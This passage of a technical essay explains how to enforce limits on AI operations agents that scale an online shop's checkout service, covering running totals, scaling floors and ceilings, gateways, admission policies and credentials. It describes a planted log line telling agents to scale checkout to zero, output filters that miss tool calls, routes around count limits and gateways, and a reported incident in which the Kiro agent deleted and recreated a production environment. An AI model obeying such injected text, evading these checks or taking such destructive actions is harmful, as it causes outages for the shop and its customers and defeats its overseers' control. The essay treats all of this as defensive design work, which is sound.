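The rule for a running total adds up the amounts requested in the last five minutes and forbids any transfer that brings the sum to 3,000 or more. The gateway therefore allows two transfers of 1,000 within five minutes but refuses a third, which would bring the sum to 3,000. An engineer who wants to allow exactly 3,000 has to write "more than 3,000" instead.

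A similar rule could cap removals from the checkout service if the scaling tool takes the number of instances to remove as its input. Dogwood can sum only the inputs of an action. If the input were the new instance count, the five removals would have the inputs 20, 17, 14, 11 and 8, and their sum would not show how many instances were removed. With the number to remove as the input, a rule that forbids removing more than four instances in an hour would allow the first removal of three and refuse the second. Additions would not restore the allowance, because the rule sums only removals. The gateway would refuse the second removal without asking a person, but engineers can add a rule that allows an action after a recorded approval.

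A running total can fail when requests arrive at the same time. InfoQ gives an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request is checked, so all three go through. If it counts requests instead, the third brings the total to $6,000 and is blocked. A transfer that fails for some other reason then still counts toward the cap, but that error is safer than letting the agent exceed it.

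AWS's sample cool-down has the same weakness. It also checks for completed transfers, so two simultaneous removals of checkout instances would both pass. Engineers could add a limit of one request per minute, which would stop the second removal whether or not the first had finished.

The DynamoDB fault in 2025 was also a matter of timing. A program correctly found that its list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, but then ran so slowly that another program installed an even newer list first. The slow program replaced that list with its own older one, which a clean-up process then deleted, leaving no addresses. To avoid this kind of error, an enforcement point should check the total and add the proposed removal to it in a single operation, so no other request can rely on the old figure.

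Rules that depend on history have other drawbacks. According to InfoQ, the gateway has to store a reliable log of events, checks can take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's tools for formally analysing rules don't work on conditions about past events. Engineers can use those tools to check a simple range for gaps, but they have to rely on testing for a running total.

### Totals that several agents share

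Dogwood's counts and sums cover only one session, a group of requests with the same ID. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the calling application chooses the ID and that a new ID starts a new history. AWS warns that a call limit is therefore no defence against a determined caller. The limit can also fail by accident, because AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, and an operations agent might reasonably start one for each alert. Three alerts in an hour would then allow the agent twelve removals instead of four.

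The problem gets worse when several agents work on one service. When a gateway authenticates its callers, it ties each session to the caller's identity, so two agents with separate identities have separate histories even if they send the same session ID. Suppose three agents are working on the checkout service, one to cut costs, one to investigate slow responses and one to prepare a release. If each removes four of the service's 23 instances within the hour, each stays within its cap, but only 11 instances are left. Without authentication, callers that send the same session ID share a history, but the gateway can't tell them apart, and AWS describes its history-based rules as advisory in that case.

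Agents that AWS hosts are an exception. If a request goes through the gateway to such an agent, and the agent then calls a tool through the gateway, AWS passes along the original caller and session, so the calls count towards one total, provided everything is in the same AWS account and region.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a history-based rule also erases the history, because it ends the sessions in progress and the next ones start with no history. An engineer who tightened the cap during an incident would therefore give every agent a fresh allowance, at least temporarily. The longest window is 24 hours, so a rule cannot detect a slow decline over a week.

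AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes another kind of AgentCore limit, which can cover several agents at once because it can group traffic by tool or target as well as by caller. These limits restrict traffic, such as the number of requests, and do not keep a running total of instances. Their windows are a second or a minute long, so even a limit of one request a minute would let an agent make all five removals in four minutes. By default, the gateway also lets requests through if the limiting service is unavailable.

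A running total for the checkout service would work better than one for each agent or session. The enforcement point would record every change in the instance count, whoever made it, and compare each proposal with the last hour's total. If an engineer had just removed four instances by hand, an agent's proposal to remove three more would go to a person. One agent could use up the allowance that another needs, but this is tolerable for removals, which can usually wait. InfoQ reported in August 2026 that AWS planned to add rules for groups of agents, including locks, to Dogwood.

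### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock trading had this problem well before operations agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

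Knight's software divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Some old code in the program had once kept a running total of the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that kept the running total to another part of the software and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed a new version on seven servers but missed the eighth. When trading began, a setting intended for the new version started the old code there. The old code no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders. It made over 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

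No small order was recognizable as a mistake on its own. Knight limited order prices, but the limit did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had a gross limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits too, but these did not count outstanding orders, much like a Dogwood rule that sums only completed transfers. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new version from the seven good servers, causing them to run the old code as well.

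By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its net position was $350 million, but its gross position was $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has applied since 2011 and requires brokers to have controls that block apparent duplicate orders and orders of the wrong price or size, whether singly or over a short period. The controls must also block orders that would take a running total past a preset credit or capital threshold. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. Knight's violations included not connecting its thresholds to the software that sent orders. Similarly, a dashboard showing that 15 checkout instances were removed in the past hour doesn't limit removals unless the enforcement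 point checks that number before allowing the next one.

The rule requires these thresholds both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Companies with several operations agents could similarly set one cap for each agent and another for the service. The first would prevent a faulty agent from using up the whole allowance, and the second would prevent several agents from removing too much between them.

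## Choosing the numbers, and when they must change with conditions

The checkout service's pre-approved range of 8 to 24 instances and its hard limits of 5 and 40 come from figures the shop's engineers can measure or look up.

### The floor

The floor is 8 instances, the fewest that can handle the night load if an availability zone fails. Load is lowest at night, when customers send 500 requests per second, which takes five instances. Eight instances spread across three zones as 3, 3 and 2, so losing any one zone leaves at least five. Seven spread as 3, 2 and 2, so losing the largest zone leaves four, which can handle only 400 requests per second.

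Amazon applies the same rule to its own services. According to Amazon Builders' Library's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, a service in three zones runs 50 percent more capacity than it needs, so each zone works at 66 percent of its load-tested level. A checkout service that needs five instances would therefore run 8, since 50 percent more than five is 7.5.

Amazon's engineers prefer not to depend on launching instances after a zone fails, although running five and adding more only when needed would be cheaper. For each launch, the cloud provider has to find a physical server, connect it to the network and storage, and issue credentials. The new instance then has to download its settings and register with other systems. Any of these steps can fail, and they are more likely to when part of the system is already having problems. Instances that are already running don't need them.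 AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* still treats the spare capacity as a business decision, to be weighed against the cost of an outage.

### The ceiling and the hard limits

The ceiling comes from the database, which accepts 500 connections. The engineers reserve 20 of these for administrators and maintenance jobs. Each checkout instance opens 20, so the database has room for (500 − 20) ÷ 20 = 24 instances. A 25th would take the reserved connections, which an administrator might need to fix the resulting problem. Google recommends working out how much extra load the systems behind a service can absorb and setting the autoscaler's limits accordingly.

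The ceiling also has to be high enough for evening traffic. At 1,500 requests per second, 15 instances can handle the load, and 23 are enough to keep handling it if a zone fails, so a ceiling of 24 leaves one instance to spare.

A person who approves 30 instances first has to enlarge the database or cut each instance's connections from 20 to 16, so that the database has enough connections for all of them. An agent that can change only the instance count can't do either, which is a good reason to limit it to 24 instances.

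The upper hard limit of 40 is the quota on the shop's cloud account, so it works only if nothing else in the account uses that quota. If another service were running ten instances there, the checkout service could get only 30. Google suggests giving services separate quotas, which may mean putting them in separate projects.

The lower hard limit is 5 instances, just enough to carry the night's demand. A person can approve 5, 6 or 7 instances if they have a reason to give up protection against a zone failure for an hour.

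### Start-up time, safety margin and cost

New instances take time to start, so engineers have to size the service for the demand it will face when those instances are ready. Suppose a checkout instance takes four minutes to start and demand grows by 50 requests per second every minute in the early evening. If demand is 1,000 requests per second when a new instance starts launching, it will be 1,200 by the time the instance can help. To survive the loss of a zone at that point, the service needs 18 instances rather than the 15 that would be enough for the current demand.

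The floor of 8 does not need this addition. Eight instances have spare capacity for 300 requests per second at night, and demand growing at that rate would take six minutes to use it up. The same spare capacity cannot also cover a failed zone, so engineers who want protection against both at once have to add the two amounts.

The figure of 100 requests per second per instance also needs regular checking. Google advises engineers to establish capacity by load testing "rather than tradition", because a cluster may no longer handle the load it could three months ago. If a new release reduced each checkout instance to 90 requests per second, three of the four limits would be wrong. The floor would have to rise from 8 to 9, five instances could no longer carry the night's demand, and the evening would need 26 instances, more than the database allows.

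Demand forecasts can be wrong by far more than any sensible margin. Before the game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, its developer, Niantic, tested its software at up to five times its most optimistic traffic estimate. According to Google, the actual traffic was nearly 50 times the estimate. A pre-approved range can't allow for an error that large, and it doesn't have to, because people will be watching the launch. Google also warns against mistaking launch-day traffic for the steady load, so engineers who widen a range for a launch should narrow it afterwards.

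When engineers are unsure about the floor, they should round it up, because extra instances cost little compared with failed payments. At 20 cents per instance per hour, the eight extra instances that protect the evening peak cost $1.60 an hour. If the agent left 24 instances running through an eight-hour night instead of 8, the shop would waste about $26, and it could easily lose more than that in a minute of failed payments. Engineers need to be more careful with the ceiling, because an extra instance there can take connections away from the rest.

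### Where a fixed range fails

The rule that gives a floor of 8 at night gives other numbers at other times.

| Requests per second | Instances that carry the load | Instances that also survive losing a zone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (night) | 5 | 8 |
| 700 (afternoon) | 7 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,500 (evening peak) | 15 | 23 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 24 |

At the evening peak, the range alone would therefore allow a cut from 23 instances to 8, which would leave almost half of requests to wait or fail.

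Raising the floor to 23 would prevent this, but the agent could then choose only 23 or 24 instances, and the shop would run 15 more than it needs all night. A single fixed floor can't both keep enough instances running in the evening and let the service shrink afterwards.

Fixed limits are still common around language models that scale services. *SAIR* (2026) describes an experimental autoscaler in which a language model sets the number of copies at each stage of a machine-learning pipeline. The software holds every decision to the same limits of one to eight copies per stage and a change of no more than two per step. Within these limits, the model could still cut a busy stage from eight copies to one in four steps.

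### Floors that follow the clock or the load

The simplest improvement is a timetable. The shop's engineers could set the floor at 8 for the night, 11 for the day and 23 for the evening. A monitoring fault cannot affect a timetable, but a timetable takes no account of unusual days. On a quiet holiday it would keep too many instances running, which costs little. If a sale began at 3 a.m., it would allow a cut to 8 while customers were sending 1,500 requests per second.

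The engineers could instead compute the floor from live load. They would divide current requests per second by 100 and round up to get the number of instances needed to carry the load, then add half that number and round up again. Autoscalers already compute their instance counts similarly. Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* explains that its autoscaler normally recommends enough machines for the highest load in a recent period, and can also forecast load from past processor use.

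A moving limit can miss an agent's mistake because it relies on the same measurements that may have misled the agent. Suppose a monitoring fault at the evening peak hides two-thirds of the traffic, so that 1,500 requests per second look like 500. The agent concludes that 8 instances are enough. The enforcement point reads the same figure, computes a floor of 8 and allows the change.

A measurement can also be accurate but late. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites Machiraju and colleagues' survey of 60 autoscaling studies, which found that the main unsolved problems are slow measurements and the delay before a scaling change takes effect. If the shop's figures were five minutes old while demand grew by 50 requests per second each minute, the enforcement point would use a figure of 1,000 requests per second when the true figure was 1,250. It would compute a floor of 15 instances, although 1,250 requests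 per second need 13 instances and therefore a floor of 20.

It therefore helps to compute the floor from a different measurement than the one the agent is likely to use. At Slack in 2021, a floor based on processor use would have fallen while the servers were still needed. A floor based on incoming requests would probably have worked better, but request counts can also be too low. At one point in Pokémon GO's early months, the game's front-end servers were refusing many connections that did not appear in the monitoring, so true demand was 200 percent higher than Google and Niantic had observed. Both companies concluded that they should measure load as close to the customer as possible.

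Another protection is to apply the higher of two floors, one from the timetable and one from the live figure. The answers to a proposed cut from 23 instances to 8 would then be as follows.

| Floor | Evening peak, correct reading | Evening peak, reading of 500 | 3 a.m. sale, correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| From the timetable | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| From live load | Ask | Allow | Ask |
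| Higher of timetable and live load | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The combination fails only if the reading is too low on an unusual day. If the reading is too high, the floor rises and the agent has to ask before removing unneeded instances, which costs the shop a few dollars. Because the fixed floor of 8 still applies beneath the other two, a wrong reading can't make the service less safe than the fixed range alone would.

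The ceiling shouldn't rise with the load in the same way. *LLMs in Cloud* also describes a survey by Jeong and Jeong of attacks that send traffic to make a service scale out and use up its owner's budget. A ceiling that rose with traffic would help the attacker. The database also has no extra connections in a busy hour, and other work may leave fewer available. For example, a large reporting job that took 100 connections would leave room for only 19 checkout instances. Live information can therefore justify lowering the ceiling, but a person should decide whether to raise it.

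### Limits on the predicted result

Engineers can limit the likely effect of a change instead of the instance count. For example, a rule could allow any change that leaves each checkout instance with at most 100 requests per second, even after the loss of a zone. For scaling, this is the same calculation as the floor from live load, but the rule can also cover other actions. If the agent proposes to divert traffic from another service to the checkout service, a range for the instance count would not block the change, because the count stays the same. The load per instance would rise, however, and might exceed the rule's limit.

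More complicated actions need a simulation. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, test an agent's proposed repairs on a simplified copy of the system. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50 percent longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The program adds up the time that nearby services spend degraded, giving busier services more weight, to get the repair's predicted damage. It then computes

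confidence = 1 − (predicted damage ÷ worst damage among the proposed repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

and carries out the repair without asking if the result is at least 0.6. Reversibility is 0.9 for undoing a configuration change and 0.1 for restarting a service. If both repairs had half the worst predicted damage, the first would score 0.95 and go ahead, while the restart would score 0.55 and wait for a person.

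Cai and colleagues introduced five kinds of fault into a test application and ran 500 trials. When a GPT-4-level model carried out its repairs directly, 25.6 percent of the services that had been healthy got worse. With the simulation and the confidence rule, the figure was 5.2 percent. Restricting the model to five types of action, with no simulation, accounted for over half of that improvement, reducing the figure to 14.2 percent. The simulation added about eight seconds per action, and people had to review 35 percent of the actions.

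A weakness of the confidence formula is that the confidence can't fall below the reversibility score, because the ratio of predicted damage to the worst damage is never more than 1. Undoing a configuration change therefore always scores at least 0.9 and goes ahead, however much damage the simulation predicts. The formula ranks the available repairs by risk, but a limit also has to stop the agent when every available repair is dangerous.

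A simulation also depends on its inputs. If a monitoring fault hides two-thirds of the evening's traffic, the replay will omit that traffic too. Even with correct data, replaying the previous five minutes just before the evening rise would show that 11 checkout instances are plenty. Cai and colleagues, whose five action types don't include scaling, acknowledge that a repair that looks safe in the simulation can still be carried out on the wrong service.

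*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), on mobile-phone networks, warns that a simulated copy of the network can drift from the real one and make wrong predictions. In its design, cautious safeguards that use only live data take over when the copy isn't working properly. The checkout service could likewise fall back on its fixed range. Test results also need caution. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, concludes that two other studies of agents in restricted test environments do not justify broad autonomy in production.

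### Google's real-time risk evaluation

Google has fixed rules about what its agents may do, and it also assesses every action an agent proposes against current conditions, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The assessment takes into account releases in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and the service's remaining error budget, which is the amount of failure its reliability target still permits.

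Their example is draining a cell, which means removing one location from the load balancer so that its traffic goes elsewhere. This may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. The same is true of draining one of the checkout service's zones. With 18 instances in the afternoon, draining a zone leaves 12, which can easily carry 700 requests per second. At the evening peak, those 12 would fall 300 requests per second short of demand.

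Before a change takes effect, a separate execution service does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress. For a drain, it also checks that enough capacity is available elsewhere and applies a global rate limit, whether the request comes from an agent or a person.

The dry run and the capacity check catch different mistakes. A dry run of the mistyped command at Amazon S3 could have shown the engineer that it would remove too many servers. A dry run of a cut to 8 checkout instances would list the 15 that the agent meant to stop. Only a comparison with demand would show that the remaining 8 are too few.

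When the risk score is high or the state is abnormal, the execution service needs an engineer's approval before it acts. Google calls this a downgrade from its third level of autonomy to its second. The same rules can therefore require approval for an action that was routine an hour earlier.

The objection to moving limits largely doesn't apply to the downgrade, because it only makes the limits stricter. An engineer gets an unnecessary request if the risk score is too high, but even if it is too low, the agent can do only what the fixed rules already allowed. The main drawback is delay, often at a bad time, because an incident that calls for a repair is also a sign of abnormal conditions. An engineer at the checkout service might reasonably let a high risk score delay removals but not additions within the range. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give a formula for the score or report how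 often it is wrong, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also takes conditions into account when choosing whether to refer a decision to a person, but it refers fewer decisions when the engineers on call are busy. On a test system of 41 services, 11.2 percent of its decisions led to a repair that failed or made things worse, and it referred 36.5 percent to a person. For a version with a fixed referral threshold, the figures were 12.4 percent and 43.8 percent. When the engineers' workload was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program referred 2.8 percent of decisions, compared with 7.2 percent for the fixed version.

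Engineers' attention is limited, so a program that uses it well is valuable. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when the agent's measurements and past experience are least reliable. The program has some protection against this because it separately rejects any repair that is too widespread, too hard to undo or too uncertain. Removing instances is simpler to handle, because the instances can stay if nobody is free to approve their removal.

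*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes another condition, an error budget for the agent itself. If the target is 99 percent good decisions, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions may get ten wrong. As it uses up this budget, more of its actions go to a person. This would catch an agent that has become unreliable, but only after it has made several mistakes.

### Ranges drawn from past behaviour

Engineers who don't want to derive limits can take them from the service's history. If the checkout service has run between 8 and 23 instances for the past three months, they could approve that range. This is quick and works even if nobody fully understands the service.

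The main fault of a range based on the past three months of usage data is that it is most restrictive when something unprecedented happens. If a service's biggest sale ever needs more instances than it has ever run, the agent would have to stop and ask just as customers arrived. Some of this delay is useful, because the agent has no experience of such a day and a person should probably look. But an engineer who knows about the database can approve 24 instances in advance, while the usage data gives no reason to choose 24 over 23 or 30.

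Slack's outage shows that the period used to set a range can matter a lot. When people return from their holidays, Slack's traffic goes overnight from its quietest time of the year to one of its busiest days. A range based on the previous two weeks would have been at its lowest that morning. Slack also needed more servers than usual to recover because the network was still unhealthy, so even a range based on normal working days might have been too low.

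The historical record also includes mistakes. If a fault once left the checkout service with six instances on a quiet night and nobody complained, six would look normal in the record. Only the calculation shows that the service would have failed if it had lost a zone.

Cai and colleagues face a similar problem with their labels of low, medium and high risk. They set the boundaries so that each label covers about a third of the values from 50 past incidents. A "low" label therefore means that an action looks less harmful than most of the recorded actions. If most of the recorded actions were very harmful, an action labeled "low" could still be harmful.

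History works better as a source of warnings. In a short article, Malesevic and Heiser explain that Google labels its past incidents with risk categories, and that its agents can consult them before making a repair. Dai and colleagues use past incidents to train five models to predict the outcome of a repair. When the predictions disagree strongly, the program treats the situation as unfamiliar and asks a person. At the checkout service, the approval request could include a note when the requested count is one the service has never run, without changing the limits.

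### The design space in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have a well-developed method for finding a safe range by experiment. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) sets out the method, which comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body that writes common guidelines for drug regulators. A manufacturer studies how its raw materials and process settings affect a medicine, then proposes a "design space", the combinations of materials and settings it has shown to give acceptable quality. Once the regulator approves the design space, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires a new approval.

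In one of the guideline's examples, more than 80 percent of a tablet has to dissolve, and the result depends on two settings. When the first setting is 46, the second can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can be anywhere from 43 to 54. The full design space has a curved edge because the acceptable range for one setting depends on the other. A manufacturer can give up part of that space in exchange for simpler fixed limits of 44 to 53 for the first setting and 0 to 1.1 for the second. Every combination within those limits still meets the 80 percent requirement.

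The checkout service's range of 8 to 24 instances does not meet this standard. The acceptable count depends on demand, and only 23 or 24 instances would work at every level of demand from 500 to 1,500. The range of 8 to 24 includes every count that is right at some time of day, but many of those are wrong at other times. A floor that rises with demand is closer to the curved edge in the tablet example. The guideline also accepts limits that change over time, as in a drying process, and the timetable is similar.

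Under the guideline, a manufacturer may find a "proven acceptable range" for each setting while holding the others constant, but those ranges together do not make a design space. Suppose the shop tests 24 checkout instances with 20 database connections each, then 12 instances with 40 connections each. Both tests use 480 connections and succeed. If the engineers then let the agent choose up to 24 instances and up to 40 connections per instance, it could choose both maximums and need 960 connections, so they should limit the product of the two numbers.

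Results from a small test may not apply at full scale, so the guideline requires manufacturers to justify using them. It recommends measures that don't depend on the size of the equipment, such as the shear force on a mixture instead of the speed of the mixer. For the checkout service, load per instance is a suitable measure. The engineers can keep the same rule, that each instance should normally stay below two-thirds of its tested capacity, whether the service runs 8 instances or 80.

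To follow the method, the shop's engineers would run the service at several levels of demand, disconnect a zone each time and record the smallest number of instances that kept payments working. They would also test 24 instances against the database. According to the guideline, finding the point of failure can be helpful but isn't essential, so they wouldn't have to break the service to approve a range.

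A drug manufacturing process usually changes much less often than an online shop's software, which may have a new release every week. Each release could change an instance's capacity or the number of connections it opens, so the engineers would have to repeat at least the main load tests. Otherwise, if a release made the software slower, an operations agent would still have approval to work within last month's range, which nobody had tested on the new version.

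Drug regulators also have degrees of approval. In a later guideline, Q12, the European Medicines Agency explains that a change that would need prior approval may need only notification when the process is better understood. An annex from the US FDA (2021) lists categories for moderate notifications, low notifications and changes that need no report. The shop could add an answer between "allow" and "ask", in which the agent makes the change and immediately tells an engineer. This might suit a cut from 24 instances to 22 at the evening peak, which leaves plenty of capacity for customers but slightly too little to survive the loss of a zone.

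## Where the limits are enforced

Suppose a sale starts one afternoon, while 12 checkout instances are running, and the agent proposes "set checkout to 36". This request should go to a person for approval, because 36 is above the ceiling of 24 but below the hard limit of 40. Several components could enforce this, each with different information. The agent writes the request under its instructions and calls a tool, perhaps through a gateway. The tool passes the request to the platform that runs the service, which checks the credentials and the content. The cloud provider then supplies machines if the account's quota allows.

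| Possible enforcement point | Requested count | Current count | Recent changes | Can hold a request for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Yes | If the agent looks it up | Only those in its conversation | Only if the agent complies |
| Tool | Yes | If it looks it up | If it keeps a record | If engineers build that in |
| Gateway | Usually | If it looks it up | If it keeps a log | Yes |
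| Platform's admission check | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Credentials | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Account quota | Only the account's total | Only the account's total | No | No |

### The agent's instructions

The engineers can tell the agent to keep checkout between 8 and 24 instances and to ask before going further. This is worth doing because the agent can then take the limits into account when it plans, but if it ignores the instruction, the request for 36 goes ahead. The agent may lose track of the instruction during a long investigation, or follow one that an attacker planted. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives the example of an attacker who controls one program on a cluster and writes a log line with an instruction for any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. The paper's design assumes that such attacks succeed and that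 the attacker can then choose the agent's tools and inputs, so every limit that matters has to be outside the agent.

Some companies add a filter that checks what the model writes. Potluri (2026), in *Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage*, tested one such filter, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, with an agent that manages cloud infrastructure. The filter checked the model's text but not its tool calls, so an agent could write that it would scale a service safely and then call a tool that deletes the service.

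The test had 100 prompts, of which 60 were dangerous: 20 risky changes to production, 20 destructive operations and 20 attempts to trick the agent. According to the article's subtitle, the filter alone missed 18 of the 60, and a system with five layers caught them all. But the article's results show that the five layers missed one production change and two of the tricks. The article also doesn't explain the figure of 18. The filter it describes was tuned to miss nothing and wrongly blocked 40 percent of prompts. If that means 40 of the 100, the filter blocked every harmless prompt as well as every dangerous one.

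One engineer ran the test and revised the system through four versions, apparently on the same prompts, so the final score probably overstates how well the system works. The result is better as an illustration than as an estimate of the error rate. A more useful finding is that 43 percent of the correctly blocked prompts were caught only by the layer that looked up whether the target was currently a production resource. The test provides little evidence about how the system handles the size of a change. Potluri's risk score gives any scaling action 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so requests for 18, 36 and 400 instances would score the same.

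### The tool

A scaling tool can compare the requested number of instances, such as 36, with the ceiling, and return an error or message the engineer on call if the request is too high. It can also check how many instances are running and how busy they are. Amazon added a check of this kind after the 2017 S3 outage. Because the same program does both the checking and the scaling, the service stays unchanged if the tool crashes before it acts.

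A check in one tool doesn't cover the others. If the agent also has a terminal, it can run the platform's own scaling command there. Under the stricter standard that Papapanagiotou and colleagues set for Google, no infrastructure tool should be able to take down production by itself, whoever calls it. This also protects against people's mistakes, but engineers have to build the protection into every tool an agent can reach.

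### A gateway

A gateway puts the check in one place for all the tools behind it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends a policy engine the agent, the user, the tool, the tool's inputs and session details. Without the inputs, a rule couldn't distinguish a request for 18 instances from a request for none. The paper's sample rules refuse any request for zero instances and hold all other scaling requests in production for a person to review. The request for 36 would wait, but so would an ordinary request for 13. The shop's engineers could let ordinary requests through by adding a check that the number is between 8 and 24.

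A gateway is a good place to enforce approval thresholds because it can hold a request while a person decides and can keep the history needed for running totals. It works best when the tool's input is the final number of instances. If the input were the number to add, the gateway would first have to look up the current count, since "add 24" means a total of 36 when 12 instances are running but 47 when 23 are.

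The most serious failure is a request that bypasses the gateway, for example if the agent gets hold of credentials and contacts the platform directly. Podala Narasimha's design keeps those credentials in the tool servers and blocks the agent's network access to everything except the gateway, the language model and the service that looks up network addresses. If the gateway fails, the agent can't change anything. This is safer than letting requests through unchecked, but the shop loses the use of its agent, possibly during an outage.

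### The platform's admission check

Kubernetes applies its admission policies to every request that reaches it, including requests made directly with stolen credentials. Podala Narasimha's sample policy prevents agents from deleting services, scaling them to zero or changing anything in the cluster's control areas. If the policy fails to run properly, Kubernetes rejects the request. The shop's engineers could write a similar policy that rejects counts below 5 or above 40.

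That policy would let the request for 36 through whether or not a person had approved it. An admission policy accepts or rejects a request immediately, so it can't wait for a person to approve it. If the engineers made it reject everything above 24, it would also reject a count of 36 that a person had just approved at the gateway. It therefore makes sense to put the hard limits in the admission policy and the approval thresholds in the gateway. An agent that got around the gateway could then scale to 40 instances without approval, but not to 400.

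Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some limits in both places, because the gateway has more information and the admission check is harder to avoid, but the copies can become inconsistent. If a slower release meant that the checkout service needed six instances at night instead of five, somebody would have to raise the lower hard limit in both places.

An admission policy can also miss requests if it covers the wrong accounts. The sample policy applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster. But in the same design, agents can't access Kubernetes directly, and tool servers make the changes under their own accounts. The full design covers those accounts too, but an engineer copying only the sample would leave them out. It would be safer to apply the hard limits to every account and exempt the few engineers who may need to exceed them.

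### Credentials and quotas

Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid scaling, but they can't allow scaling while forbidding a replica count of zero. An AWS permission that capped a scaling group's maximum size at 40 would allow a maximum of 36. Like an admission policy, it could not send a request to a person for approval.

Credentials are more useful for keeping other systems out of an agent's reach. Google forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials, and gives each agent a separate identity that has access only when the agent needs it. AWS announced a similar service, IAM for Agents, in December 2026. It gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Engineers need such identities to write rules that apply only to agents.

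The account quota is the last check. If another service is using ten of the 40 instances the quota allows, checkout stops at 30 even if the agent requested 36. An agent that doesn't check the result may carry on as if it had all 36. A quota doesn't prevent removals, but it still caps the number of instances when every earlier check has failed, unless the agent can get it raised.

The request for 36 could pass all these checks and still cause an outage, because the database has enough connections for only 24 instances.

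### Other routes to the same capacity

An agent that can't set checkout to 36 may get the same capacity another way, such as by using larger machines. That is a sensible suggestion when the number of machines is capped, so the agent may not be trying to evade the limit.

| Route | What a check on checkout's count finds | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 12 instances with machines three times the size | Still 12 | A limit on total processors or on cost |
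| Run 24 checkout instances and a second group of 12 | 24 and 12, both in the range | A limit on all the instances that serve checkout |
| Raise the autoscaler's minimum and maximum to 36 | Nothing until the autoscaler acts | The same limits on the autoscaler's settings |
| Change the count in the service's configuration file | A request from a different account | A person's review of the file, and limits that cover every account |
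| Delete the service and recreate it with 36 instances | A new service, with no earlier count to compare | A ban on deletion, and limits on new services |

Larger machines could overload the database as easily as additional machines if each opened three times as many connections. The second group is harder to catch because its settings may not show that it belongs to checkout. The simplest protection is to let the agent resize existing groups but not create new ones.

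Podala Narasimha lets agents propose changes to configuration files without prior approval, because a person reviews each change before it takes effect. A deployment program then applies the change under its own account, so a policy for agents' accounts would not check it. Enforcing the limit therefore depends on the reviewer noticing one number in what may be a long list of edits.

Deleting and recreating the service is the most dangerous route because no instances are running until the new service starts. If it fails to start, nothing is left to handle the traffic.

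### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. The AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally have required.

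Amazon replied that the cause was a user's misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Amazon employees had also described a second outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denied that this one affected AWS, and according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson later said it happened elsewhere in the company.

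The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened. On either account, the engineer's permissions were too broad, and no later check stopped the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, which is a reason to apply the checks to people as well as agents. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

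Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer, so this limit alone would not have prevented the outage.

### Google's execution service

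Google, AWS and Microsoft all build enforcement points around their operations agents, but none describes a built-in setting for a scaling range such as 8 to 24. Microsoft comes closest because it lets operators write scripts that check a request.

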